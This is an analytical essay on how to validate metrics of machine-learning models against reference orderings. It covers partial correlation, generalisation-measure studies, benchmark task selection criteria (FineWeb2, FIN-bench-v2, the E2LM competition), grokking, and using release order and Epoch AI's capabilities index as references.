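An easy precaution is to check how well simple substitutes for a metric recover the same order. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) proposes a score for how sensitive a language model's training is to small disturbances. Across ten checkpoints of one run, the score had a correlation of 0.640 with how far apart the training updates ended up after a disturbance. The learning rate had a correlation of 0.984 and the size of the update 0.979, so either would predict the separation better than the score.

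A metric can lose to a substitute and still contain something that the substitute lacks. Partial correlation is a way of checking. If x is the metric, y the construct and z the rival,

r(xy·z) = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

Suppose x and y have a correlation of 0.90, and each has a correlation of 0.95 with training loss. The partial correlation between x and y, controlling for loss, is (0.90 − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²), or about −0.03, so loss accounts for all of the apparent strong agreement between them.

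*Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* reports a partial correlation of 0.692 between its sensitivity score and the growth of a disturbance, after controlling for learning rate and update size. With only ten checkpoints, the p-value was 0.057, which is probably too low because neighbouring checkpoints share most of their history. In predictions on a separate training seed, the score had no consistent advantage over a combination of simple baselines. The score may well contain some extra information, but the evidence for it is weak.

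Partial correlation can't control for training time when the reference ordering is the checkpoint number itself. Removing training time from a ranking by training time leaves no variation, so the formula gives 0/0. The researcher needs either a separate measurement of the construct or a control narrower than time. Loss is the obvious candidate for that control, but it falls partly because a model learns the things that metrics try to measure, so controlling for it can remove the construct along with the rival explanation.

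If there is a separate measurement, the researcher can remove the trend from both series. *Why Does Train-Validation Separation Emerge?* fits a straight line over time to each series and correlates what remains. It repeats this with quadratic and logarithmic trends, which can remove a shared curve that a straight line leaves behind. It also correlates changes over about one epoch (one pass through the training data).

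Correlating changes works well for random walks. Ernst and colleagues point out that the correlation between the steps of two independent walks tends to zero as the walks get longer. The method is less reliable for smoother drift. The changes in Yule's sine waves are also sine waves with the same period, so correlating them would reproduce the original problem. A similar problem arises in training when two quantities both move quickly at first and slowly later, because their changes shrink together.

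The researcher can also replace the textbook p-value with a comparison against correlations known to be meaningless. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) uses this approach to find when two training runs stop resembling each other. It removes the trend from both accuracy curves, correlates them in windows of 20 epochs, and compares each result with the range of 250 null correlations. When validating a metric, shuffling the checkpoints to create the null would destroy the drift and bring back the original p-values. A better null would use other quantities from the same run that also drift but have no plausible connection with the construct.

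### Changing one factor at a time

Statistical controls work only for rival explanations that someone has thought to measure. An experimenter can instead train many models and compare those that differ in a single respect. The best-known attempt at this concerns the generalisation gap, which is how much more often a network makes mistakes on new data than on its training data. Researchers can measure this gap directly, unlike the properties that interpretability metrics are meant to capture. They also have many complexity measures, which are numbers computed from a trained network that should be larger when the gap is larger.

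Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested about 40 generalisation measures. They trained 2,187 image classifiers, one for each combination of three values of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. They stopped training each network at the same training loss, because otherwise the loss alone could have predicted the generalisation gap.

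They worried that a measure could get a good τ over all the networks for a trivial reason. Suppose a measure ranks networks perfectly by depth and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. Because depth had a large effect on the gap, this measure would score τ = 0.362. Their remedy was the granulated Kendall coefficient. For each setting i, they formed groups of networks that share every other setting, computed τ within each group G, and averaged:

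ψᵢ = (1/mᵢ) Σ τ(G)

where mᵢ is the number of groups. They then averaged over the n settings to get Ψ = (1/n) Σ ψᵢ.

*On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) explains the calculation with a small example that has three settings: learning rate, batch size and optimiser. To find ψ for the learning rate, one fixes the other two settings, such as a batch size of 64 and the SGD (stochastic gradient descent) optimiser, and compares the two networks that remain. With only two networks, τ is 1 if the measure orders their gaps correctly and −1 if it doesn't. There are four such pairs, so a measure that gets three right and one wrong has ψ = 0.5.

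These are some of the results from Jiang and colleagues:

| Measure | τ over all networks | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Depth, with random guesses otherwise | 0.362 | 0.11 |
| Number of parameters | −0.175 | −0.154 |
| Path norm, from products of weights along paths through the network | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, scaled by the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |

The path norm is barely distinguishable from the fake measure that uses only depth when both are scored by overall τ, but it is clearly better by Ψ. Ψ averages seven values of ψ, and the path norm's values are very uneven. It scores 0.934 for changes in depth and 0.049 for changes in learning rate, and depth alone supplies 43 percent of the total. The path norm would therefore be almost no help in comparing networks trained at different learning rates.

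Even when the other settings are held fixed, the setting that varies could explain why a measure agrees with the ordering by generalization gap. Ranking networks by dropout rate alone gives ψ = 0.969 for dropout, so a measure that merely reflected the dropout rate would score very high in those comparisons. Jiang and colleagues warn that a setting may change both the measure and the generalization gap when neither affects the other. Averaging over seven settings reduces this risk, since one measure is unlikely to reflect all of them by accident.

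A second test used mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For pairs of networks, it measured how much knowing which network has the higher value of a measure reveals about which has the larger gap, once the values of up to two settings are known. Each measure's final score is its lowest over all choices of those settings, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number of parameters scored 0.00, because depth and width together determine it. Sharpness scored 0.054, about the same as the true gap with a moderate amount of added noise, which scored 0.050.

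This test ignores the direction of the relationship. A measure based on the spectral norms of the layers scored 0.036, one of the better results, although its overall τ was −0.537. The measure carries information about generalisation, but it clearly fails to validate the theory behind it, because the networks it rates as most complex tend to generalise best and the theory suggests the opposite.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, object to the averaging. A theory of generalisation, they argue, is only as strong as its weakest part, and a good average can hide cases in which a measure is always wrong. They compared pairs of settings that differ in one respect, with ten networks from different random seeds on each side. If G is the gap and C the measure, the sign-error is

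SE = ½ E[1 − sgn(G′ − G) · sgn(C′ − C)]

which is the share of comparisons that the measure gets wrong. A coin flip scores 0.5. They then took the worst result over all the pairs of settings instead of the average.

Each of the 24 measures failed on at least one pair of settings, where it predicted the wrong direction for every combination of seeds. Most measures handled changes in training set size well, and nearly all of one promising measure's failures when depth changed came from one of the two image datasets.

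I would not have expected any measure to pass such a strict test, and Dziugaite and colleagues call the result a beginning. Whether to judge a measure by its average or its worst case depends on the claim. A developer who wants a rough ranking of many varied networks may accept occasional reversals. A metric that people use to decide whether a particular change made a model safer needs to work for that kind of change, and a good average over other changes gives little assurance that it does. Reporting each factor separately, with its worst case, serves both purposes.

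### Items on which the rivals disagree

Dziugaite and colleagues give a simple example of how a measure can follow its construct in every ordinary case without any causal link. A linear classifier multiplies an input x by weights w and predicts from the sign of w · x. Some mathematical bounds on its error depend on the norm of w, roughly the size of the weights. Such a bound may match the error across classifiers trained in the usual way. But doubling every weight after training doubles the norm without changing any predictions. A validation needs items like the doubled classifier, where the rival (the norm) changes but the construct (the error) doesn't.

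In most sets of items, a simple property such as size orders only a few pairs differently from the reference, and a high overall correlation doesn't show how few. Suppose that ordering ten models by size matches the reference on 40 of the 45 pairs and reverses it on the other five. A metric that responds only to size will score a Kendall's τ of (40 − 5)/45 = 0.78. Only the five reversed pairs can show whether a metric has captured more than size. The researcher could have had many more such pairs by including some small models trained for a long time and some large ones trained briefly.

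### When the reference is unreliable

Low agreement can also be the reference's fault. Suppose the reference gets each comparison right with probability q, the metric gets it right with probability p, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, and a little algebra gives an expected value of

τ = (2p − 1)(2q − 1)

If the reference is right 90 percent of the time, a perfect metric will reach a τ of only 0.8 on average. An observed τ of 0.6 would then imply that the metric is right in about 87.5 percent of comparisons, instead of the 80 percent it would imply if the reference were flawless. If the metric and the reference share errors, the observed τ can exceed 0.8.

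Jiang and colleagues estimated the effect of noise by ranking networks by the true gap plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. This noisy oracle reached only 0.714 for overall τ and 0.360 for changes in width, where the maximum is 1. The sharpness measure's ψ of 0.269 for width is therefore not far below what an almost perfect measure achieved. The oracle isn't a strict upper limit, because sharpness scored higher on batch size (0.570 versus 0.380).

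The reference can also be too noisy for a comparison to be worth making. Dziugaite and colleagues had 4,000 pairs of settings that differed only in width, but kept only 328 because the difference in the gap for the others was too small to distinguish from noise. Differences between SAE scores may also be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checks for this by comparing rankings across training seeds.

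Benchmarks have this problem when one of the rankings rests on few questions. In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) present a tool that takes a description of what somebody wants a model to do and finds relevant questions in more than 20 benchmark suites. For some uses, a dedicated test already existed, which they call the gold set. They ranked eight models on the retrieved questions and on the gold set, and checked whether the rankings agreed. Eight models make only 28 pairs, so each reversed pair lowers τ by 0.07, and a small set of questions can easily cause several reversals by chance.

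They therefore computed three versions of τ, each averaged over 50 random draws:

| Version | Rankings compared |
|---|---|
| τ_ret | Retrieved questions, and equally many questions drawn from the gold set |
| τ_gold | The whole gold set, and a draw about the size of the retrieved set |
| τ_sanity | Two separate draws of that size from the gold set |

The value of τ_gold shows how much agreement is possible with so few questions, even when both rankings come from the same test. The important quantity is the shortfall, τ_gold − τ_ret. I think τ_sanity is a slightly fairer ceiling, since τ_ret also compares two rankings from small sets, but Diddee and colleagues found τ_gold and τ_sanity fairly close for most tasks.

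The shortfall was small for some uses, but for others τ_ret was far below the ceiling, and sometimes near zero or negative, even though human annotators had judged the retrieved questions at least partly relevant on average. On questions about Hinduism, models at the top of a multiple-choice test could fall almost to the bottom when asked to complete a passage. Having too few questions can't explain a gap that large, but the format, the scoring or a difference in what the questions test might. Calling one set "gold" doesn't show that its ranking is better, because the gold set is itself a benchmark whose validity is open to doubt.

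### Severity

A test is severe if a metric that doesn't measure its construct would probably have failed it. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this:

LR = P(pass | the metric measures its construct) / P(pass | it doesn't)

The odds that a metric is valid after it passes the test are the odds before the test multiplied by the ratio of a valid metric's chance of passing to a wrong metric's chance. Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that the metric is valid, and a valid metric would put five stages in perfect order 90 percent of the time, failing otherwise because of noise. The value of a pass then depends on how likely a wrong metric was to pass. The 5 percent in the last row is an assumption for a test with some noise.

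| What the metric does if it is wrong | Chance that it passes | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the metric is valid after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives random scores | 1/120 | 108 | 99% |
| Drifts steadily, in either direction | 1/2 | 1.8 | 64% |
| Follows something that always rises in training | 1 | 0.9 | 47% |
| Follows a rival that the items put in a different order | 0.05 | 18 | 95% |

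The usual p-value corresponds to the first row, where a wrong metric gives random scores. A proposed metric is more likely to be wrong because it follows some other quantity. If a wrong metric is equally likely to be random or to follow a quantity that always rises, it passes just over half the time, and the ratio is again about 1.8. Adding checkpoints makes a random metric less likely to pass but doesn't affect a metric that follows the rising quantity, so the ratio can never get much above 1.8. Testing the same metric on items that distinguish the intended quantity from the rising one would give a ratio of 14, even if those items were noisier and a valid metric passed only 70 percent of the time.

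Failing an easy test can be stronger evidence against a metric than passing it is for the metric. In the steady drift case, a valid metric fails 10 percent of the time and an invalid one fails half the time. If the metric initially has a 50 percent chance of being valid, a failure lowers that to about 17 percent, while a pass raises it only to about 64 percent.

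## Training progress as the reference

The easiest reference ordering to obtain is the sequence of checkpoints from one training run. A researcher scores the checkpoints with a metric and checks whether later ones score higher, assuming that later checkpoints have more of the property the metric is meant to measure.

The most detailed versions of this test come from people choosing benchmark tasks for small models. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, describe a collection of web text in over 1,000 languages for training language models. To test whether a processing step such as removing duplicates improved the text, they trained two otherwise identical 1.46-billion-parameter models, one on the processed text and one on the unprocessed, and compared their benchmark scores. They did this in nine languages, including Chinese, French, Swahili and Telugu. The comparisons required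 benchmarks on which a small model improves soon after training starts. Many benchmarks in these languages are machine translations, and some are so hard that a small model does no better than guessing.

### Four criteria for a useful task

Penedo and colleagues tested 197 candidate tasks and kept 84. For each language they took the set M of models that they had trained on existing datasets, and measured monotonicity as the average Spearman correlation between training step and score:

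ρ̄ = (1/|M|) Σ ρ(steps, scores of model m)

The sum runs over the models in M, and a task needed an average of at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient. For example, if the scores of ten checkpoints have the ranks 1, 2, 3, 5, 7, 9, 10, 8, 6 and 4, from first to last, the score peaks at the seventh checkpoint and ends below its value at the fourth, but ρ is still 0.59.

To measure the signal-to-noise ratio, they trained four models on unfiltered web text with different random seeds. At each step s they divided the four models' mean score μₛ by its standard deviation σₛ, and then averaged over the n steps:

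SNR = (1/n) Σ μₛ/σₛ

They required a ratio of at least 20, except on tasks in which the model writes its own answer. Those tasks are noisier, but they can reveal when a model that does well on multiple choice replies in the wrong language. The ratio's numerator is the whole score instead of the improvement over guessing, so a task on which the models have learned nothing can pass if it has enough questions. For example, random guesses on 1,200 questions with four options each would average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.0125, a ratio of 20.

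The criterion of non-random performance catches such tasks. If b is the score from guessing, and σ_end is the average of σₛ over the last five steps,

non-randomness = (best final score in M − b) / σ_end

and a task needed at least 3.

To measure ordering consistency, Penedo and colleagues ranked the models at each checkpoint in the second half of training and averaged Kendall's τ between consecutive rankings. If the leading model keeps changing from one checkpoint to the next, we can't use the task to tell which dataset is better. The researchers couldn't find a reliable threshold, so they reported the values without using them to select tasks.

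Scores on a task can rise with training even if the task is poor at comparing models. In the published results, an Arabic reading task called SOQAL had a monotonicity of 0.74 but an ordering consistency of 0.11, so the ranking of models at one checkpoint barely predicted the ranking at the next. The models may have been about equally good at the task. The paper states that every selected task met the monotonicity threshold, but its tables include two that missed it, the Chinese part of AGIEval at 0.46 and the Swahili version of Belebele at 0.44.

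Belebele asks the same reading-comprehension questions in many languages, with slight differences in scoring. Its monotonicity was 0.85 in French, 0.81 in Russian, 0.61 in Arabic and 0.50 in Turkish, so monotonicity can't depend on the questions alone. It also depends on the models, their training text and the quality of the translation.

### Tasks that failed in Finnish

Kytöniemi, Piha and colleagues (2025) used the same four ideas to choose tasks for *FIN-bench-v2*, a Finnish benchmark suite. They trained four models with 2.15 billion parameters on different Finnish datasets, and a fifth on English text as a control. They adopted the monotonicity threshold of 0.5 and also required an ordering consistency of at least 0.7. Of the 72 FineWeb2 tasks with a published ordering consistency, 33 fall below 0.7. This comparison is rough because ordering consistency depends on which models are ranked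 and how far apart the checkpoints are.

Their signal-to-noise rule differs from FineWeb2's. If S is the median of the last five scores, σ their standard deviation and B the score from guessing, the rule requires

(S − B)/σ − 3 > 0

for the typical prompt. In other words, the score must exceed guessing by more than three standard deviations. This makes up for a slip in the rule for non-random performance. That rule takes the larger of zero and the best score's margin over guessing, and requires the result to be at least zero, which is always true. Elsewhere the paper calls a value of zero unacceptable, so the authors probably meant "greater than zero".

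These tasks failed the criteria, and Kytöniemi and colleagues dropped them:

- ScaLA, which tests whether a model recognises grammatical sentences
- XL-Sum, which consists of news articles to summarise
- GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics problems
- MMLU, a large set of exam questions in many subjects
- six tasks from the original FIN-bench: arithmetic, cause and effect, empirical judgments, intent recognition, misconceptions and sentence ambiguity

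The task on empirical judgments, for example, failed on monotonicity, noise and ordering consistency. Putting one or five worked examples in the prompt raised scores on the failing tasks by only about 5 percent, and the tasks still failed. The rule for tasks that passed was generous, since the researchers kept all wordings of the prompt if one wording met the criteria.

A Finnish model of this size may have had no mathematical reasoning to measure after 100 billion tokens (word-pieces) of training, so dropping GSM8K doesn't show that it is a bad test of mathematical reasoning. The misconceptions task is harder to interpret because a model that learns more from the web may learn popular errors along with the facts that contradict them. There is therefore no firm reason to expect even a perfect metric to rise steadily.

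The best of the five models trained entirely on text that software had translated from English, and it consistently beat the models trained on text by Finnish writers. Kytöniemi and colleagues suspect that it had an unfair advantage, because most of the tasks are also translations and probably share the style of its training text. Monotonicity and ordering consistency cannot detect this advantage. A task that rewarded familiarity with translated Finnish would meet both criteria, because the model's score would rise during training and it would consistently rank first across checkpoints.

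### A competition with a check on content

Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*, asked entrants to design tests of scientific knowledge that work early in training. They released checkpoints of models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters, up to 200 billion tokens, and withheld the checkpoints from there to 1 trillion. Each entry's total score was

0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance

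Half of signal quality is the Spearman correlation between training step and score, with negative values set to zero. The other half is autocorrelation, which measures how closely the sequence of scores resembles itself after a shift of ℓ checkpoints. For the n scores, Yagoubi and colleagues average the absolute correlation |ρ_ℓ| over all shifts from 1 to L, where L is a quarter of n:

autocorrelation = (1/L) Σ |ρ_ℓ|

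The autocorrelation term rewards smooth curves whether they rise or fall. A score that fell in a straight line throughout training would receive zero for monotonicity but most of the available points for autocorrelation, so its signal quality would be roughly 0.4 or more, compared with 0.285 for the standard version of MMLU.

Ranking consistency uses two models of each size, one with more layers and one with wider layers. The organisers find which has the higher average score between 100 and 200 billion training tokens, then calculate how often that model also leads at later checkpoints. They call this share Kendall's τ, but random rankings would score about 0.5 on it, not 0. The baseline, a reworded MMLU called MMLU-var, scored 0.837, which is the average of 1 for the smallest size, 1 for the largest and 0.511 for the middle one. At the middle size, the early leader was therefore ahead at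 only about half of the later checkpoints. The two architectures may have been equally good at that size, so there may have been no true order to recover.

For scientific compliance, the organisers trained two 1-billion-parameter models with the same architecture, one on ordinary web text and the other on a mixture of educational text, mathematics and code. The compliance score is the average advantage of the science-trained model across checkpoints, or zero if it has none. They published results for existing benchmarks, including these:

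| Benchmark | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.384 |
| SciQ | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.316 |
| HellaSwag | 0.992 | 0.936 | 0.000 |
| MMLU | 0.285 | 0.574 | 0.400 |
| MATH | 0.266 | 0.672 | 0.494 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.342 | 0.716 | 0.000 |

HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most sensible ending for a description of an everyday situation. It had the best signal quality and ranking consistency of all the benchmarks tested, so anyone choosing a test of scientific knowledge by training curves alone would have picked it. But the science-trained model had no advantage on it. Even with a compliance score of zero, HellaSwag came fourth in the total score, ahead of GSM8K. The organisers kept such tests off the official leaderboard with a separate check, in which GPT-4o judged whether each question needed specialist knowledge. 10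 percent of HellaSwag's questions and all of MMLU's passed.

A benchmark can test academic knowledge and still get a compliance score of zero. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, did so, most likely because both models were close to guessing. HellaSwag also scored zero, but its smooth rise rules out that explanation. A high compliance score doesn't prove that a benchmark tests science, either. IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as how to format an answer, scored 0.353, nearly as high as MMLU-var. More than a fifth of the science mixture was computer code, and a model can learn many things from code besides science.

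A benchmark score can rise because a model has improved at an easier skill than the one the benchmark is meant to test. SciQ, for example, consists of science questions with a supporting passage, and in 82 percent of them the correct answer appears word for word in the prompt. A model that got better at copying a suitable phrase from the passage would score higher on SciQ without learning any science. The organisers planned to remove such questions from entries.

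MMLU and MMLU-var have the same kind of content but very different curves. Standard MMLU prints four options and asks for the letter of the correct one. MMLU-var prints only the question, and the evaluator compares the probabilities the model assigns to each answer as a continuation. Small models early in training apparently can't yet handle the lettered format, although they assign higher probability to many of the right answers. The MMLU-var curve shows that small models do learn some science in their first 200 billion tokens, and that the problem with MMLU was its format rather than its questions. Someone who saw only the flat MMLU curve might have concluded that the models learned no science in that period, or that MMLU doesn't measure knowledge.

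### Selecting for the result

If tasks were chosen for a suite because their scores rise monotonically during training, the suite's monotonicity isn't evidence of its validity. The published monotonicity values are also likely to be somewhat too high, since tasks that looked more monotonic because of random noise were more likely to be selected.

New training runs solve only part of the problem, because HellaSwag scores would very probably rise on them too, even though HellaSwag doesn't measure scientific knowledge. The competition's hidden checkpoints are a weaker safeguard than new runs because they continue runs that entrants could already see.

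Penedo and colleagues wanted to compare datasets, so they don't need monotonicity as evidence of validity. They chose tasks using models trained on other people's datasets, so the selection did not obviously favour FineWeb2, and its later success on those tasks is a real result. It shows that models trained on FineWeb2 score higher on tasks that improve early, which is a narrower claim than that they are better models.

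Selection also changes what a suite covers. Kytöniemi and colleagues set out to add mathematics to their benchmark, but the final list of 12 tasks contains none because GSM8K and arithmetic both failed selection. The suite therefore cannot measure a Finnish model's mathematical ability, even when later models are good at it. Selection is most likely to exclude tests of abilities that emerge late or suddenly, since small models score near chance on them for most of their training. Kytöniemi and colleagues released the settings for the excluded tasks, so somebody with larger models could test them again.

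### When later does not mean more

The test assumes that the measured property increases during training, which is safest to assume for broad skills that training directly improves. A language model is trained to predict text, so its skill with ordinary language should improve over most of a normal run. Internal properties change less predictably, even in very small networks.

Some networks memorise their training examples, perform badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly begin to get those right. Researchers call this grokking, and often study it in networks that learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. Many also measure the structure of the network's representations. One common metric is effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a matrix uses substantially. A low effective rank suggests a simple, compressed solution.

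*At-Grok Is Not Converged* (Truong, 2026) found that the effective rank at the moment of grokking does not describe the solution the network finally reaches. The matrix that represents the input numbers kept compressing for at least 10,000 more steps. Effective rank at grokking was three to five times its final value in simple feed-forward networks and 1.3 to 1.5 times in transformers.

The early reading can also hide differences between networks. Truong limited the size of the weights to slightly different levels in different runs. In two of these runs, effective rank at the transition was nearly the same, at about 46 and 48. After much longer training, it ended at about 42 in the first network, which had only partly learned to generalise, and at about 12 in the second.

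A researcher who expected a metric of simplicity to reach its final level as soon as test accuracy did would wrongly reject effective rank, which was tracking a real change that came later. Saving more checkpoints around the transition would not prevent this mistake. The timing also varies with the architecture. Adding LayerNorm, a standard operation that rescales activations, to an otherwise unchanged transformer reduced the share of compression complete at the transition from 0.87 to 0.25. Two networks with the same accuracy at the same step can therefore be at very different stages of compression.

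Truong recommends recording separately when accuracy rises and when the representation metric settles, and checking that the metric has settled. In some of the feed-forward networks, effective rank levelled off after grokking and then fell again much later. These are small networks trained on artificial tasks, and Truong doesn't claim that any particular published study drew a reversed conclusion. But even generalisation can decline with more training, and Truong cites work by Prakash and Martin in which test accuracy eventually fell back to chance while training accuracy stayed perfect.

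Interpretability itself may decrease during training. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduces a score for single units in image classifiers. The method collects images that activate a unit strongly and images that activate it weakly. It then takes two new images, one of each kind, and uses a model of visual similarity to estimate the probability of telling which is which from the examples. The unit's score is the average over 20 such trials, where 0.5 is chance.

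In a ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained for 100 epochs, this score's average was already well above chance before training. It jumped to about 0.93 in the first epoch, then slowly declined as the network's accuracy improved. Across 835 finished models, those with higher accuracy also tended to have less interpretable units (correlation of about −0.5).

This score would have failed FineWeb2's monotonicity rule. If it had risen after the first epoch and then fallen after each of the remaining 99, its Spearman correlation with training time would have been −0.94. But the result would have depended on the choice of checkpoints, because somebody who checked only the network before training and after one epoch would have reported a large increase in the expected direction.

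The decline could mean that units become harder to understand, perhaps because they first respond to simple patterns and later to combinations that a few example images can't convey. It could also mean that the score increasingly underestimates how understandable the units are. The score agrees well with people's performance on the same task, which favours the first explanation. However, that comparison used fully trained models, so it doesn't directly confirm how the score changes between the first and last epochs. To test this, researchers would need to repeat the comparison with people on units from early and late checkpoints.

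The order of training stages after the initial phase can serve as a reference for some constructs but not others. Developers usually begin with a base model, which continues text, then tune it to follow instructions, and often train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Instruction following should improve from the base model to the tuned one, because the tuning rewards it. The ability to predict ordinary web text need not improve, and may get worse, since training no longer rewards it. The effect of reinforcement learning on honesty or on the interpretability of features would depend on what the developers rewarded, so the order of the stages doesn't provide a reference for either.

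The format of an evaluation can also create an order between training stages. Base models tend to do better when the evaluator compares answers as continuations, and instruction-tuned models when the prompt lists the options. Kytöniemi and colleagues found that listing the options raised Gemma 3 27B from 0.57 to 0.70 on a set of science questions, but lowered another instruction-tuned model, Poro 34B Chat, from 0.87 to 0.53 on analogies. Changing the format can therefore move a score as much as a stage of training might. Even without this problem, three stages alone are too few to test a metric.

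### Interpreting a pass and a failure

A metric that rises across checkpoints responds to something that changes in training, and noise and difficulty don't hide the change. That is enough to justify using it to monitor a run. If the ranking of models is also stable, the metric can help to choose between datasets at that scale. Neither result is much evidence that the metric measures the intended construct, because a quantity that merely drifts upwards in training would pass as well. Ordering consistency compares neighbouring checkpoints, and a ranking can change very little at each step and still reverse over a whole run. It is therefore weaker evidence that early rankings predict later ones than Kytöniemi and colleagues take it to be. The competition's comparison of early leaders with leaders up to 1 trillion tokens is a better test of prediction.

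A metric that doesn't rise during training may still be a valid measure. The construct may not have increased, the models may be too weak, the format may be too difficult, or the score may be too noisy. Researchers can check most of these explanations by changing the format, as MMLU-var does, adding questions, training more seeds, or including larger models. If the score still doesn't rise, that is strong evidence against the metric, provided there is separate evidence that the construct increased between those checkpoints. In modular arithmetic, researchers can get that evidence for generalisation by counting correct answers on new problems. There is no equivalent count for the interpretability of a network's units, so a falling score is a reason to investigate further, not to discard the metric.

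Researchers can also compare checkpoints in a way that doesn't depend on training time. The competition's compliance score compares two models that have the same size and amount of training and differ only in their training text. A quantity that rises in every run would rise in both models and show no gap between them, as happened with HellaSwag.

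## Release order as the reference

Researchers can also order finished models by release date. Release dates are public, unaffected by any metric, and available for models from every developer, whereas few developers publish checkpoints. Using release order as the reference assumes that later models have more of the construct than earlier ones. This is a safe assumption for general capability over several years, but often not over a few months or for other constructs.

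Release order can depend on which date is used for a model. The research organisation Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 as published on 20 December 2024, but gives 16 April 2025 as the release date of the version tested. GPT-4.5, which has a lower capability score than o3, came out in February 2025. The scores therefore match the release order of these two models only if o3 is given the April date.

### What else changes with the date

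Later models have usually had more training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. OpenAI had increased it about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the final training run of GPT-5 very likely used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, which came out about five months earlier. Developers had typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, as for post-training, which shapes how it answers. In late 2024, new techniques for training models to reason at length made post-training much more effective. By a rough estimate, a developer could now cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance, so OpenAI concentrated on post-training a smaller model.

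The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from over 50 benchmarks, shows how far release order and compute order can diverge:

| Model | Release | Compute of final run (operations) | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 137.6 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |

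A metric that followed only the compute used in the final training run would rank GPT-5 below both GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. The index ranks it above both, as release order does. These two pairs are stronger evidence than the other four, on which release date and compute agree. However, Epoch AI labels its compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative. The pairs also don't rule out a metric that follows a developer's total spending. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from roughly $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are counted.

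Because post-training has changed, a year between release dates also doesn't represent a fixed amount of progress. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length.

Reasoning models also write far more before they answer. The index covers GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" effort setting and Claude Opus 4.1 with up to 32,000 tokens of reasoning, while GPT-4 had no reasoning stage. A language-model judge that simply scored longer responses higher could rank newer models higher. A benchmark whose questions could be answered from memory could do the same. The GSM8K mathematics problems have been public since October 2021, so each new model since then could have had them in its training text.

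### Record-setters and the full list

The index comes from a formula in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. For model m and benchmark b,

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, α_b is its slope, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models near that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI, for example, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but the slope is 0.08 for the first and 0.21 for the second. As capability goes from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

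According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, benchmark scores are the only data in the fit, with no assumption about release dates or compute. Release order is therefore independent of the index, except that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so the order of those two models can't test the index. Dates may also influence the index indirectly, because people write new benchmarks to be hard for existing models.

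In 2026, Epoch AI published an analysis of the 17 models that had led the index after GPT-4, up to June 2026. Their scores rise with release date without exception, because a model qualified only if it surpassed every earlier one. If all 168 models in the index had been given random scores, the record-setters would still have risen in perfect order. The nth model would have had a 1/n chance of beating all its predecessors, so the expected number of record-setters would have been 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/168, or about 5.7. The actual number, counting GPT-4, is 18, which is far higher, so the index does follow something that rises over time. The count doesn't identify what that is, and some of the records may be noise, since any increase qualified, however small.

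A test of the index needs the full list, which includes models that scored lower than their predecessors:

| Earlier model | Index | Later model | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 125.8 | GPT-4, June 2023 | 121.7 |
| Claude 2, July 2023 | 119.4 | Claude 2.1, November 2023 | 117.9 |
| o1, December 2024 | 142.7 | Llama 4 Maverick, April 2025 | 133.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 144.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, May 2025 | 142.6 |
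| GPT-5, August 2025 | 150.0 | GPT-5.1, November 2025 | 149.8 |

The two 90 percent intervals overlap in every row except the one with o1 and Llama 4 Maverick, which come from different developers. The other reversals could be noise or real declines between versions. A test against release order would count all five as errors in the index.

Ho and colleagues looked at the full list, fitting 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Estimated capability rose over time, although the fit used no dates. This rules out random estimates, but the estimates could still be tracking something else that changes with release date, so the remaining checks matter more.

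The rankings broadly match users' experience, with GPT-5 above o3, for instance. This is weak support, because users know which model is newer and have often seen the developer's benchmark results.

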